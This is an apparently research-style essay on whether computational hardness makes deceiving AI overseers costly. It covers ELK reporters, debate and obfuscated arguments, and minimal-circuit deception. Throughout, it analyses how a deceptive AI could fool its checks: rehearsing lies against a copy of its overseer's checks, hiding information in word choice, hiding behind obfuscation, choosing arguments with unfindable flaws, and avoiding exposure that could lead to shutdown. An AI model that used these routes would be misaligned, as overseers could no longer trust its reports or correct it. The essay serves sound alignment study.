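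Hardness can return when votes have different weights, as shareholders' votes do. Suppose a coalition wants A to win, each member can veto one candidate, and the rivals B and C are level. The members may need to split their vetoes so that exactly half their total weight falls on B and half on C. Deciding whether they can is NP-complete, like the puzzle of picking numbers that add up to a given total, but it is easy when the weights are small whole numbers. In separate experiments on this rule, Walsh found hard cases only when the other votes were highly correlated and left the election finely balanced. Adding one independent voter made those cases easy.

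### The defenders' reply

Supporters of the computational barrier have several answers. *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) argues that worst-case hardness is a necessary first step, because a problem that can be solved efficiently in every instance can't be hard on average. This is correct, but a worst-case proof only leaves open the possibility of a barrier.

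A second answer is that some of the evidence for average-case easiness is weak. Procaccia and Rosenschein defined "junta" distributions, which were meant to be so hard that a method that did well on them should also do well on most realistic elections. *Frequency of Correctness versus Average-Case Polynomial Time and Generalized Juntas* (2008) shows that many NP-complete problems are easy in this sense under some junta distribution. Success on such a distribution is therefore poor evidence that a problem is easy in practice. This criticism doesn't affect Walsh's experiments or the theorems about random lies, which don't use junta distributions.

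The strongest answer is a general limit on how accurate shortcuts can be. According to *The Complexity of Manipulative Attacks in Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (2011), no efficient method for an NP-hard problem can keep its errors to a polynomial number among the inputs of each length unless P equals NP. *The Complexity of Online Voter Control in Sequential Elections* (2012) describes a stronger limit. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, there is some positive ε for which the number of errors on inputs of length n is not bounded by any constant multiple of 2^(n^ε).

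This limit still allows a manipulator to use a method that rarely errs. A method that made 2^√n errors on inputs of n bits would be compatible with it. For inputs of 1,000 bits, that is about three billion errors among 2^1000 inputs, or fewer than one in 10²⁹⁰. *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (2012) also specifies that the results concern deterministic methods, whereas a manipulator can use random choices.

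The defenders have a stronger objection, which is that real votes aren't uniformly random. Friedgut and colleagues accept this, and add that their kind of theorem is consistent with only a few voters being able to find a useful lie efficiently. Faliszewski and Procaccia leave the question open for the same reason. But structure in the votes can also help the liar. If voters and candidates can be placed on a single line, such as left to right, and everyone prefers candidates nearer their own position, the search often becomes easy. *Elections in the Post-Quantum Era* (2024) reports that most rules stay hard under several looser kinds of structure, though this too is worst-case hardness.

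STV still has a reputation for resisting manipulation. *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting* (2026) lists NP-hardness among its protections, along with the low probability that an election is manipulable at all and the mental effort manipulation requires of voters. Walsh's results suggest that the rarity of opportunities protects STV more than NP-hardness does. The theorems and experiments also assume that voters know everyone else's ballot, which they seldom do. The mental effort would be much less of an obstacle for an AI with a computer and a good model of its overseer.

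### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists want to predict the shape from the sequence. Theorists studied a simplified version of this problem in which the chain is a string of beads on a grid. Some beads avoid water, and the best fold puts as many of these as possible next to each other. Even a chain of 21 beads has nearly 900 million possible layouts on a flat square grid. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the best fold on a three-dimensional grid is NP-hard, and another group proved the same for the flat grid.

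In 2020 DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most of the proteins in CASP14 about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them. CASP is a contest in which groups predict structures that laboratories have found but not yet published. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 out of 100, and its typical error in the backbone's position was about the width of an atom. At CASP16, in 2024, the assessors found that the entrants as a group had got the overall fold right for all the target domains, which are the units of a protein that fold on their own. Large complexes, RNA and proteins that switch between shapes are still harder to predict.

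AlphaFold's success is consistent with the hardness proof, which covers chains of any length, including artificial ones. Natural proteins usually have only a few hundred amino acids. They also fold by ordinary physics, often within seconds, and a chain that couldn't settle into a stable shape would usually be useless to the organism. Evolution has therefore filtered out many of the hard instances.

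AlphaFold also had to predict only a shape close to the real one, whereas the theorem is about the exact best fold. And it used information that the bead model lacks. It learned from well over a hundred thousand structures that laboratories had already determined, and it compared each new protein with related ones from other species. Those comparisons help because positions in a chain that tend to mutate together are often in contact in the folded protein.

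### Go

The theorem about Go is stronger, because it doesn't depend on P ≠ NP. In 1983 John Robson proved that deciding who wins from a given position on an n-by-n board is EXPTIME-complete under a common version of the rules. EXPTIME contains the questions that some method can answer in a number of steps that grows exponentially, and theorists have proved that its hardest problems have no efficient method. (Under rules that forbid any earlier position from recurring, the exact difficulty is still unknown.)

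DeepMind's AlphaGo nevertheless beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, and beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, three to zero the following year. It used neural networks to suggest promising moves and to estimate who was ahead, so it had to examine only a tiny share of the possible sequences of moves.

Standard Go is played on a 19 by 19 board, and asymptotic theorems have no bearing on a single board size. That board has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, a finite number but far too many to list. Robson's proof also uses elaborate positions on large boards that players would never reach in an ordinary game. AlphaGo only had to play better than its opponent, not perfectly. Programs that easily beat champions can still lose to strange strategies that a perfect player would punish.

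### Which of these escapes would a deceiver have?

A deceiver would also face problems of a fixed size, because an overseer reads a report of a certain length or watches footage at a certain resolution. A proof that forgery becomes hard as length or resolution grows doesn't establish how hard it is at the sizes in use. Cryptographers estimate how much computation it would take to break a particular system, which they call its security level, but nobody has a comparable estimate for faking a factory's records.

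Training applies a filter roughly like evolution's. If developers reward an AI for work that overseers approve, and some of that work is deceptive, training will tend to reinforce the kinds of deception that the AI can find. A deceptive AI could also do its own filtering, by lying only when it knows a lie that takes little computation to produce. It loses this advantage when it can't choose when to lie. If the diamond is gone and the overseer demands a signed frame that shows it in place, the AI has to forge the signature or find a way around it.

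How much approximation helps a deceiver depends on the check. A signature check rejects a forgery that is only close, but a person looking at footage will accept many slightly different pictures, so a fake doesn't have to be exact. Similarly, an argument only has to persuade the person judging it. The closest parallel is AlphaGo's advantage over human players, since a deceiver only has to outplay its own overseer.

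An AI that has learned from human ratings has many examples of what people accept, much as AlphaFold had a library of known protein structures. It could use these examples to predict which false report people would accept. Examples are much less useful against a well-designed signature scheme, because cryptographers build these schemes so that even a large collection of valid signatures gives no known help in forging a new one.

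Mistakes may, however, be more damaging for a deceiver. If AlphaFold predicts one protein badly, a biologist can discard the result, but one exposed lie could lead an overseer to shut the AI down. The danger to the AI is smaller if it can test its lies in private. Walsh's manipulator knew the voting rule and all the other ballots, and could try each false ballot before casting one. An AI with an exact copy of its overseer's checks could do the same, but one that had to guess at some of them would risk exposure with every lie.

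## Does a consistent lie cost more computation than the truth?

A manipulator can change an election with one false ballot, but an AI that lies to an overseer has to keep its answers consistent with the evidence and with each other. If lying consistently took much more computation than telling the truth, developers might be able to use the difference to get honest answers. Most work on this idea concerns eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training an AI to report facts that it knows but its overseer can't see.

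### Two reporters

To predict the footage correctly when a plan swaps the diamond for a fake, the SmartVault's AI has to represent the swap in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues call the part of the AI that predicts footage the predictor. They consider adding a reporter, a second component that reads the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train the reporter on easy cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answered correctly in cases people can't judge.

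Two different reporters would score perfectly in this training. The direct translator finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and translates it into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person who saw only the predicted footage would conclude, and gives that as its answer. If a thief takes the diamond in full view of the camera, both reporters answer that it is gone. If a plan leaves a perfect fake on the pedestal, the translator still answers that the diamond is gone, but the simulator answers that it is there.

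The human simulator misleads the overseer as a liar would, because it gives a false answer when the AI has the information to give a true one. It isn't a liar in the ordinary sense, though, since it needs no aims of its own. Human error also favours the simulator, because if people mislabel even one fake as real, it repeats the mistake while the translator is marked wrong for the correct answer.

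### What correct answers can't settle

More training examples of the same kind would not separate the two reporters. Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of this using causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, arrows connect the facts of an environment, an agent's decisions and the score that training maximises. In one example, an AI answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine affects these measurements, but the developers have no record of it, so their score cannot depend on it directly.

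An answer is honest here if it is the value that the agent considers most probable, given what it observes. An agent is robustly capable over a range of conditions if it acts optimally in all of them. Suppose an evaluator judges every answer correctly during training but would make mistakes in some conditions outside it. By the theorem, a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may then produce one that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one.

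The proof compares a goal that rewards the true answer with one that rewards whatever answer the evaluator would give. The same answers are best for both goals throughout training, so an agent that pursues the second goal looks perfect during training but later gives wrong answers wherever the evaluator would. A companion theorem covers evaluators who make errors during training. If the agent can learn to predict those errors, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. This theorem holds for almost all environments that meet some technical conditions, including that the agent's answers don't change the facts.

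The main theorem of *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* is weaker than the title suggests. It shows that training may produce the simulator, but not how likely that is. It doesn't apply if the evaluator is right under all conditions, or if the developers have another reason to prefer one capable agent to another, such as evidence from inside the model. The authors also assume that the AI and the developers divide the world into the same variables, which makes the developers' task easier than it would really be.

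This limit concerns information, not computation. Friedl and colleagues ignore differences in computing power and assume that every agent makes the best use of its model of the world. A signature scheme's public numbers determine the secret key, so enough computation would find it, but a thousand correct labels don't determine which reporter the developers have trained, however much computing they do on those labels. Developers need something other than the answers to tell the reporters apart, and one candidate is the amount of computation each reporter does.

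### Charging for computation

Suppose developers train the reporter to minimise its errors plus a small penalty for each step of computation. If two reporters make equally few errors, training favours the one that uses less computation. That seems to be the translator, since it only has to look up what the predictor has already computed. The simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning from the footage to a conclusion, even for a single question.

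The amount of computation the simulator needs depends on the human picture of the world, which doesn't grow when the AI does, while the amount the translator needs depends on the predictor. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor with 10¹³ variables, where answering almost any human question might mean consulting a great many of them.

They make this precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. The people in their example see only the total number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and infer from changes in these counts that objects are moving. The AI tracks every cell. To report that an object is present, the translator must match its whole pattern, so a pattern with twice as many cells takes twice the computation. They assume people would observe larger objects more coarsely, so the computation needed to simulate people's reasoning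 would grow more slowly. For large enough objects, simulation then takes less computation than translation. A penalty on the length of the reporter's program fails for the same reason, because the translator has to store the patterns.

The authors find this counterexample less decisive than their others. Some inferences from footage are extremely hard, and a simulator that had to make them would need a lot of computation that the translator could avoid by reusing the predictor's results. For this to favor the translator, training would have to include enough of these hard cases, and the predictor would have to have solved them. An encrypted message on camera wouldn't help, because the predictor and the simulator might both be unable to decrypt it.

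Another proposal penalizes the reporter more the longer it waits for the predictor's calculation. If a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen and the screen later rips, the translator can answer as soon as the predictor has calculated the theft. The simulator has to wait until the predictor has also calculated the rip, because the rip affects what people will believe. But a more careful robber might tamper with the camera first and decide later whether to steal the diamond. Once the camera has been tampered with, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter penalized for waiting would answer "safe" at that point, before it is certain whether that's true.

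### Checking answers against each other

These penalties apply to each question separately. An overseer could also compare the answers for many plans and look for patterns that reveal a simulator.

In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops them. Some plans have a harmless-looking feature, such as repeatedly reading one memory location. The AI correctly predicts that these plans have a 49 per cent chance of corrupting the camera so that the diamond appears safe, and a 1 per cent chance of stopping the robber. People notice the feature but don't know what it does, and would put both chances at 1 per cent.

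With these plans the diamond looks safe about half the time. A person who sees it looking safe will think it equally likely that the camera is corrupt or that the vault stopped the robber, and very unlikely that both happened. Over many plans, the simulator therefore reports each event about 25 per cent of the time and almost never reports both. If the events were unrelated, they would coincide about 6 per cent of the time. The translator's answers don't show this pattern, so an overseer could penalise reporters that say each event is common but the two almost never coincide.

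A bad reporter could respond by adjusting the simulator's answers until the gap disappears. This requires information about which way people are wrong about plans with that feature. The obvious way to get it is to run the enormous predictor several times, which would take a lot of computation. The authors' counterexample instead uses a medium-sized model that is just capable enough to detect the human errors. Suppose the human model has size N, the medium one 2N and the predictor 10¹²N. If computation is proportional to size, a thousand runs of the medium model take 2,000N, which is one 500-millionth of the computation for a single run of the predictor. The counterexample depends on such a model existing, and the authors only roughly sketch the cheating method.

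Complexity theory gives a reason to hope for better checks, because a verifier with little computing power can check much harder claims by questioning two powerful provers who can't communicate than by questioning one. Neither prover knows what the other is asked, so they need a story that stays consistent for every possible pair of questions. Christiano and colleagues note that working out such a story is generally infeasible even in exponential time. A reporter that doesn't know which other cases the overseer will compare is in a similar position.

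However, this is a worst-case result, and its verifier has checks that reliably expose false claims. The authors doubt that consistency checks on reports about the world can be that good. If no false story could pass them, the checks alone would establish the truth. But people usually also need assumptions, such as that simple patterns will continue, to choose between equally consistent stories.

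### The disguised simulator

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas and received 197 proposals. The center's *ELK prize results* sorts most of them into groups and gives a counterexample for each group.

Several entrants proposed identifying the simulator by what it contains. It has to include a model of how people reason, so it should be easy to adapt into a program that predicts other human behaviour, and developers could penalise any reporter that adapts easily. A simulator scrambled by obfuscation is a counterexample, because nobody can reuse its parts. Researchers consider it plausible that a very strong form, called indistinguishability obfuscation, is possible, and weaker forms would be enough to defeat these proposals. Unscrambling the reporter could take more work than building a model of human behaviour from scratch, so developers could not use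 this test to identify the simulator.

Scrambling makes the simulator need more computation, but if the plain version needs far less than the translator, the scrambled one can still need less too. In that case, computational hardness protects the bad reporter, as it protects a cryptographic backdoor. The example doesn't show that ordinary training would produce such a reporter. The Center wants a method that works in every case it can think of, so it rejects a proposal if it finds one conceivable failure.

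Some entrants would instead reward a reporter whose answers help a second AI guess the predictor's internal state. A simulator could cheat by hiding information in its choice of words. Developers could reduce this by requiring short, consistent answers, which could make the hidden code much harder to compute. The reporter could still hide information in answers that no evidence contradicts, such as claims about the far side of the Moon. It could also hide information in its answer to "Did anyone tamper with the camera?" when people suspect tampering but can't confirm it.

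The proposal that seems to make cheating hardest compresses the predictor's state into a short record, still sufficient to answer a large set of questions, and shows the reporter only that record. The most efficient record might describe what people would believe, since it could omit everything meaningless to them. But the most direct way to compute such a record is to list every possible world. The Alignment Research Center doesn't know whether there is a feasible way to compute it, and expects that in practice the best compressor would translate the predictor's state in some places and simulate human beliefs in others.

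A similar mixture could result from training reporters for a series of gradually larger predictors. The first predictor might be simple enough that translation takes the least computation, and each later reporter would need only a small update to stay honest. This works until a predictor represents the world in a completely new way. The reporter then needs an extra part to handle the new representation, and a simulator might take less computation than a translator.

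Entrants also suggested training several reporters and keeping those that agree, but this doesn't help if most of them are simulators. If Christiano and colleagues had to act today, they would instead train many reporters with different penalties and treat a plan as suspect if even one reported tampering.

In another group of proposals, developers would train a model on the judgements of increasingly careful overseers and hope that it generalised to the truth. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a similar method, which trains a language model on oversight of varying quality and then asks it for the judgement of an ideal evaluator. The Center objected to the earlier versions because a model might learn how real overseers at each level produce their judgements. It would then have no reliable basis for answering as an ideal overseer, since none produced any of the data. This approach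 depends on how training generalises, and it doesn't make lying require more computation.

### Would the smallest program be honest?

Christiano's *Open question* (2018) considers a simpler case, in which developers could find the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates that each perform a simple true-or-false operation. Christiano asks whether the smallest circuit could be what he calls a daemon, a system with goals of its own that solves the problem only because doing so currently serves them.

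Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit for a task couldn't be a daemon. A daemon uses some of its gates to work out whether to do the task well. A circuit with the answer "yes" built in wouldn't need those gates, and would always try to do so. This is hard to prove because if a daemon has been cryptographically scrambled, no efficient procedure can turn it into the smaller circuit. A proof would have to show that the smaller circuit exists without giving an efficient way to find it. Christiano also thought the question had little direct importance, because almost all realistic training strongly favours simple programs, which need not be fast.

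In 2019 Evan Hubinger argued that the smallest circuit that solves a task could be deceptive if two assumptions hold. The first is that, for some collection of tasks, the smallest circuit that reaches a certain average score works by searching for a good policy and then running it, much as machine learning does. The second is that this search finds a deceptive policy on at least one of the tasks. Hubinger combines the tasks into a single task that starts by picking one of them at random. A circuit's expected score on the combined task is its average score on the original tasks, so the smallest circuit that scores well enough is still the one that searches. That circuit behaves deceptively whenever the task picked is one on which its search finds a deceptive policy.

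The proof's conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions. It doesn't depend on what "deceptive" means, so the same steps would show that the smallest circuit sometimes has some unrelated property, such as speaking French, if the search sometimes found a policy with that property. A critic could object that the smallest circuit would store good policies instead of searching for them. Hubinger answers that a stored list grows with every new task, so with enough tasks a search would be smaller. That is plausible, but Hubinger doesn't identify an actual collection of tasks that meets both assumptions, and trained neural networks aren't minimal circuits. The argument does expose a gap in Christiano's intuition, because making the whole circuit as small as possible doesn't make the search inside it favor small or honest policies.

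### A price or a barrier?

Even where honesty takes less computation than lying, the difference might only influence training. If simulation took three times as much computation as translation, a speed penalty could lead training to produce the translator. But a deceptive AI could still do the extra computation. Breaking a 128-bit signature takes more computation than a forger can do, and none of these proposals includes an argument for a gap that large.

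For single answers, a lie is unlikely to take much more computation than the truth. People can watch footage and reach a conclusion in minutes, so predicting their conclusion shouldn't take an astronomical amount of computation. Requiring consistency across many cases might create a larger gap, because a check can be quick to apply but very hard to pass with a false story. Christiano and colleagues think it quite possible that some check would give honest reporting a large computational advantage, but they haven't found one.

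As AI improves, telling the truth may also require more computation relative to lying. In cryptography, lengthening a key increases the forger's work much faster than the signer's. In the Game of Life example, however, making the predictor more detailed increases the computation needed to report the truth faster than the computation needed to predict what people will believe.

Even a modest difference in computation could be useful to developers. Christiano and colleagues would be satisfied if honest translation were a useful shortcut, so that even the bad reporter that needs the least computation had to contain an honest translator. Developers could then try to extract the translator and use it on its own. They would still need a way to find it, and that search might also be infeasible if the reporter were scrambled.

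## In a debate between AIs, does the hardness burden the liar or the honest side?

An overseer working alone has to find the flaw in a false claim. In a debate, a second AI, as capable as the first, searches for the flaw and gains by exposing it. This works well if the second AI can find the flaw. If it can't, the outcome depends on which side loses when no flaw is found.

### The game and its theorem

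Irving and colleagues propose a game in which two AIs, Alice and Bob, see a question and each state an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then a human judge picks a winner. One side's win is the other's loss, so developers can train an AI by having it play against itself.

Suppose two AIs, Alice and Bob, debate where a human judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has no reply that could change the judge's mind. A full comparison would also cover beaches, prices and the weather in each month, but the debate follows a single line of argument. If both sides argue well, each steers the debate towards the other's weakest point, so the result is also evidence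 about the arguments they didn't pursue.

To find the limits of debate in theory, Irving and colleagues replace the judge with an efficient program. If only one AI speaks, and makes one statement, the program can settle NP questions, where the answer is yes if some statement passes the program's check. If Bob may reply, the program can settle questions where the answer is yes when Alice has some statement that survives every reply. Each further turn adds another "some" or "every" and moves up one level of the polynomial hierarchy. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. PSPACE contains the whole polynomial hierarchy, including NP.

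Under the 2018 theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play gives the right answer. The proof takes two sentences because theorists already knew how to write any PSPACE question as a chain of alternating "somes" and "everys". Alice supplies the "somes" and Bob supplies the "everys".

One of the paper's examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and says there are four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The first figure is right, so Bob challenges the second. Alice then claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob challenges the second figure again. Two more challenges bring them to 15, which Alice has to call prime. The judge only has to add small numbers and check whether 15 is prime.

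For the primes up to 2^256, the same debate takes 256 challenges, and the judge's work is still easy. Alice can almost instantly make up two numbers that add to her total. But to know which half contains the error, Bob needs the true count for at least one half. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2^128 steps for a range of that size, about as much work as breaking a key with 128-bit security.

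The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computation. Irving and colleagues state this assumption openly, and describe their complexity theory results as analogies that show what would be possible if only the judge's computation were limited. But a debater with unlimited computation could also forge any signature, so the theorem can't support an argument that relies on the AI being unable to do hard computations.

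### Debates about physics

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how a team at OpenAI tested debate in the second half of 2019 with people in all the roles. Two debaters who understood a question well argued before a judge who didn't. One defended the right answer and had to be honest throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse answer. Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need a careful grasp of concepts but little mathematics. One example is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts (it stays the same). The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes.

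Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, drew attention away from their weak points, and exploited vague terms. In one debate, the dishonest debater used "the iceberg" to mean either the ice alone or the ice and the air inside it, whichever suited the argument.

The team introduced rules to stop this. Debaters had to break their arguments into explicit claims, and each round narrowed the debate to one disputed claim. They could also cross-examine a copy of their opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy had no information about which claim was now in dispute, so it couldn't adjust a definition to fit. With human debaters, the team had to approximate this copy. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of questions whose yes answers have proofs that may be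 exponentially long. This result also assumes debaters with unlimited computation.

The rules left one problem, which Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call the obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater could often produce a long argument for a wrong answer in which only a few steps were false and neither debater knew which ones. Both knew that the conclusion was false, but any particular step was probably correct, so the honest debater could truthfully say only that it had a small chance of being wrong.

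The judge can't dismiss a dishonest debater's argument just because it is long, since true conclusions sometimes need long arguments too. Suppose an honest debater gives a long, correct argument that would fail if any step were wrong. The dishonest debater can reply that there must be a mistake somewhere but that it's impossible to find. Whether the long argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees one debater who says it is probably sound and another who says it probably isn't. Any step the judge checks will be correct in the honest argument, and almost always correct in the dishonest one.

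No simple rule about the burden of proof solves this. Under the team's rules at the time, an argument stood unless the opponent could show a flaw, which let obfuscated arguments win. Under the opposite rule, an argument would fail whenever the opponent insisted it had a flaw somewhere, so a dishonest debater could defeat any long argument, even a sound one.

Barnes and Christiano looked for features that might distinguish dishonest arguments from honest ones. A dishonest argument doesn't follow the reasoning that led the debater to a belief, but an honest one may not either. An expert often reaches an answer through shortcuts learned from experience, then has to build a longer argument for a judge who doesn't share them. The honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two already had about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often needed to be at least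 99 per cent confident about individual steps for the honest side to win.

The honest debater might know from long practice that a sound argument wouldn't look like the opponent's. But this knowledge is hard to pass on to a judge, because it comes from seeing many examples and can't easily be broken into steps.

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could do this for every physics question they were studying. This is worrying, but the result comes from one team working on a small set of questions. When a commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was "not systematically", so a new reader might have spotted some of them.

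### Does RSA-2048 have prime factors?

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a security company published as a challenge. It is the product of two large primes that nobody has published. Honest argues that the number has prime factors smaller than itself, and Dishonest argues that it has none.

Honest can prove that RSA-2048 is composite without finding a factor. The Fermat test, for example, shows that 3233 is composite because dividing 2 to the power 3233 by 3233 leaves a remainder of 3162, and the remainder would be 2 if 3233 were prime. The calculation doesn't reveal the factors. Honest runs a similar test on RSA-2048 and proves that the test is always right when it reports that a number is composite.

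Dishonest picks a number X and makes two claims, that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. The second range should stop at the square root of RSA-2048. Barnes and Christiano give it no upper limit, but one of the two primes lies below the square root and the other above it, so without a limit Honest would always know which claim to attack. With the limit, the two ranges together contain only the smaller prime, so Honest knows that one claim is false but not which.

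If Honest could reliably tell which half of a range contained the prime, it could factor the number by halving the range repeatedly, reaching the prime after about 1,024 answers. Nobody is close to factoring RSA-2048 by any method. The largest RSA challenge number factored so far is the 260-digit RSA-260, which Eric Lu factored on 3 September 2026, according to Gudipati (2026), in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, estimates the security level of a number that size at 74 bits and that of a 2,048-bit number at 107 bits. By those estimates, factoring RSA-2048 would take 2^33 (more than eight billion) times as much work.

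Dishonest needs to do hardly any work, and can make the same kind of objection as Honest, saying that one of the steps in the proof about the primality test must be wrong but that it's impossible to say which. If the judge asks for more detail, both debaters can split their claims into smaller ones. Every claim the judge checks in Honest's proof will be correct, but so will nearly every claim in Dishonest's argument. The judge will find a false one only by happening to pick the tiny range that contains the prime.

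Barnes and Christiano don't believe that this example would defeat debate in practice. The two arguments look very different, and Honest might convince the judge that mistakes in a proof about primality tests are much easier to find than factors of RSA-2048. The judge could then treat the lack of any known mistake as evidence for Honest's proof without treating the lack of any known factor as evidence for Dishonest's claims. A commenter also asked why the judge couldn't check every step of Honest's proof. Barnes and Christiano worry more about the physics arguments, because the honest and dishonest versions look alike. They also note that mathematicians have sometimes accepted faulty proofs for years.

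### One flaw in a million steps

Suppose an argument has a million steps, one of which is false, and the judge checks a thousand steps at random. The chance of finding the flaw is one in a thousand. If the judge began by thinking the argument equally likely to be sound or flawed, finding no error in those thousand steps should barely change that opinion. The judge would need to check half a million steps to have an even chance of finding the flaw.

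Debate can quickly find a flaw in a huge argument only if a debater knows where the flaw is. That debater can single out one step in a million in twenty rounds of halving, since 2^20 is slightly more than a million. But a debater who has to guess which half is wrong in every round has only about a one in a million chance of ending at the flawed step.

Random checks do work on arguments that can survive a few mistakes. Suppose a conclusion can be wrong only if at least 5,000 of the million steps are false. If it is wrong, a thousand random checks will find a false step more than 99 per cent of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore still trust debate when an argument is short enough to search, or robust enough that only many flaws could overturn it. They think many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of either kind.

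They conclude that if the debaters run in polynomial time, the judge can trust only answers to problems in the complexity class MA. MA stands for Merlin–Arthur, after a story in which the powerful but untrustworthy wizard Merlin sends a proof to King Arthur, who checks it. It resembles NP, except that Arthur may make random choices and has a small chance of error. A debater with limited computation can write only an argument of limited length. If developers have enough computation to check the whole argument, they don't need a debate, because a model trained to imitate human judgement can read every step.

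This is a much smaller class than the theorem seemed to cover, if theorists are right about how these classes compare. A PSPACE question may depend on an exponentially large tree of arguments, and the original hope was that debaters could guide the judge through it without anyone writing it out. Debate could still help with arguments too large for a person to read, but only if they are small compared with the computation developers use for training.

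The conclusion has not been proved for every possible set of rules. Barnes and Christiano report that they couldn't find a way to separate the two kinds of argument. Later protocols try to protect the honest side, but *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proves a limit on what any such protocol can do if it treats human judgement as a black box.

### A seller who hides bad assets

The same imbalance can arise without any AI. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) models a bank that owns many classes of loans. In a good class, each loan has an even chance of being repaid, but a few classes are "lemons", in which every loan will default. The bank knows which classes are lemons, while buyers know only roughly how many there might be.

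The bank bundles the loans into a large number of products, each containing loans from many classes. Suppose each product contains 400 loans and pays a fixed sum unless more than 230 of them default. If all the loans are good, about 200 will default, and the product will fail only about one time in a thousand. If 60 of the 400 are lemons, it will fail nearly half the time. Mixing the loans at random would spread the lemons too thinly to do much damage. A dishonest bank can concentrate them in some of the products, so that those products fail far more often than buyers expect.

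In this model, buyers can see which classes went into every product. A buyer with unlimited computation could check, for every possible set of lemon classes, whether any group of products contained suspiciously many loans from those classes. Random mixing almost never produces such a pattern, so this buyer would detect cheating and the bank would gain nothing from it. But if 100 of 1,000 classes are lemons, there are more than 10^139 possible sets to check.

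Faster methods exist, but for suitable sizes no known method is efficient. Suppose a buyer draws a dot for each class and each product, and a line between a class and a product wherever the product contains a loan from that class. Honest mixing gives a random network, while cheating adds a cluster of dots with more lines between them than chance would produce. Arora and colleagues assume that no efficient method can tell these networks apart, and cryptographers have proposed a similar assumption as the basis for an encryption system. Arora and colleagues' assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP. It also has to be about average cases, because the bank needs a reliable way to generate networks that buyers can't analyse.

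An honest bank suffers too, because it has no known simple way to prove that its products don't contain such a cluster. In one worked example, a bank with a typical number of lemons sells its loans without bundling them, and buyers' distrust loses it about 6.2 per cent of what the portfolio would be worth with no lemons. Bundling reduces the loss to about 2.3 per cent if buyers have unlimited computation, but raises it to about 8.5 per cent if they don't. With some choices of the model's parameters, a cheated buyer couldn't prove what had happened even after seeing which loans defaulted.

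The model shows that this kind of fraud is possible under a plausible assumption, not that any bank committed it. Arora and colleagues accept that faulty pricing models probably explain the financial crisis of 2007–09, and they point out that the effect they describe would be hard to detect in historical records.

### Who has to do the search?

These two cases show that premise 5, that hardness burdens the liar more than the overseer, can fail even when the other premises about hardness hold. The factoring problem in the RSA-2048 example is as hard as the one that stops a forger, but the liar doesn't need to solve it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) aims to fix this flaw.

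Hardness burdens whichever side has to search. With a signature check, that is the forger, because the overseer rejects anything without a valid signature. If the overseer instead accepts any claim that nobody can refute, the critic has to search for a refutation. The overseer could reject every claim that lacks an easily checked proof, but this would also rule out many true claims, including those of an honest bank that can't prove its honesty.

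The two cases differ in what the liar knows, which affects how much a second AI could help. The bank knows which loans are bad. An opponent with the same knowledge could name the lemon classes and the products that contain too many of them, and the judge could confirm the pattern by counting. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater see the other's internal calculations, which they expect would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. Seeing those calculations would give an opponent an advantage over a lone buyer, but it wouldn't reveal the flaw in an obfuscated argument, because the liar doesn't know where the flaw is either.

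A deceptive AI that can choose how to argue therefore has a reason to prefer arguments whose flaws it can't find itself. An overseer can rely on premise 5 only for checks where the liar has to do the hard search, or where someone on the overseer's side already knows the answer.

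## Can oversight be designed so that the hardness burdens the liar?

Cryptographers can already make the liar face the hard search for one large class of claims, those about whether a computer ran a program correctly. In 1988 Gilles Brassard, David Chaum and Claude Crépeau proposed proof systems that are sound only because the party giving the proof has limited computing power. Cryptographers call these systems "arguments" and keep the word "proof" for systems that even a liar with unlimited computing power can't cheat. There may be arguments for false claims that pass the check, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one.

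### Short proofs of long computations

In 1992 Joe Kilian showed how to make arguments much shorter than the computations they support. The prover first writes a record of the computation in a redundant form, which spreads any error across a large part of the record. A checker has a reasonable chance of catching a false claim by reading a few bits at random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that three bits are enough for a non-trivial check.

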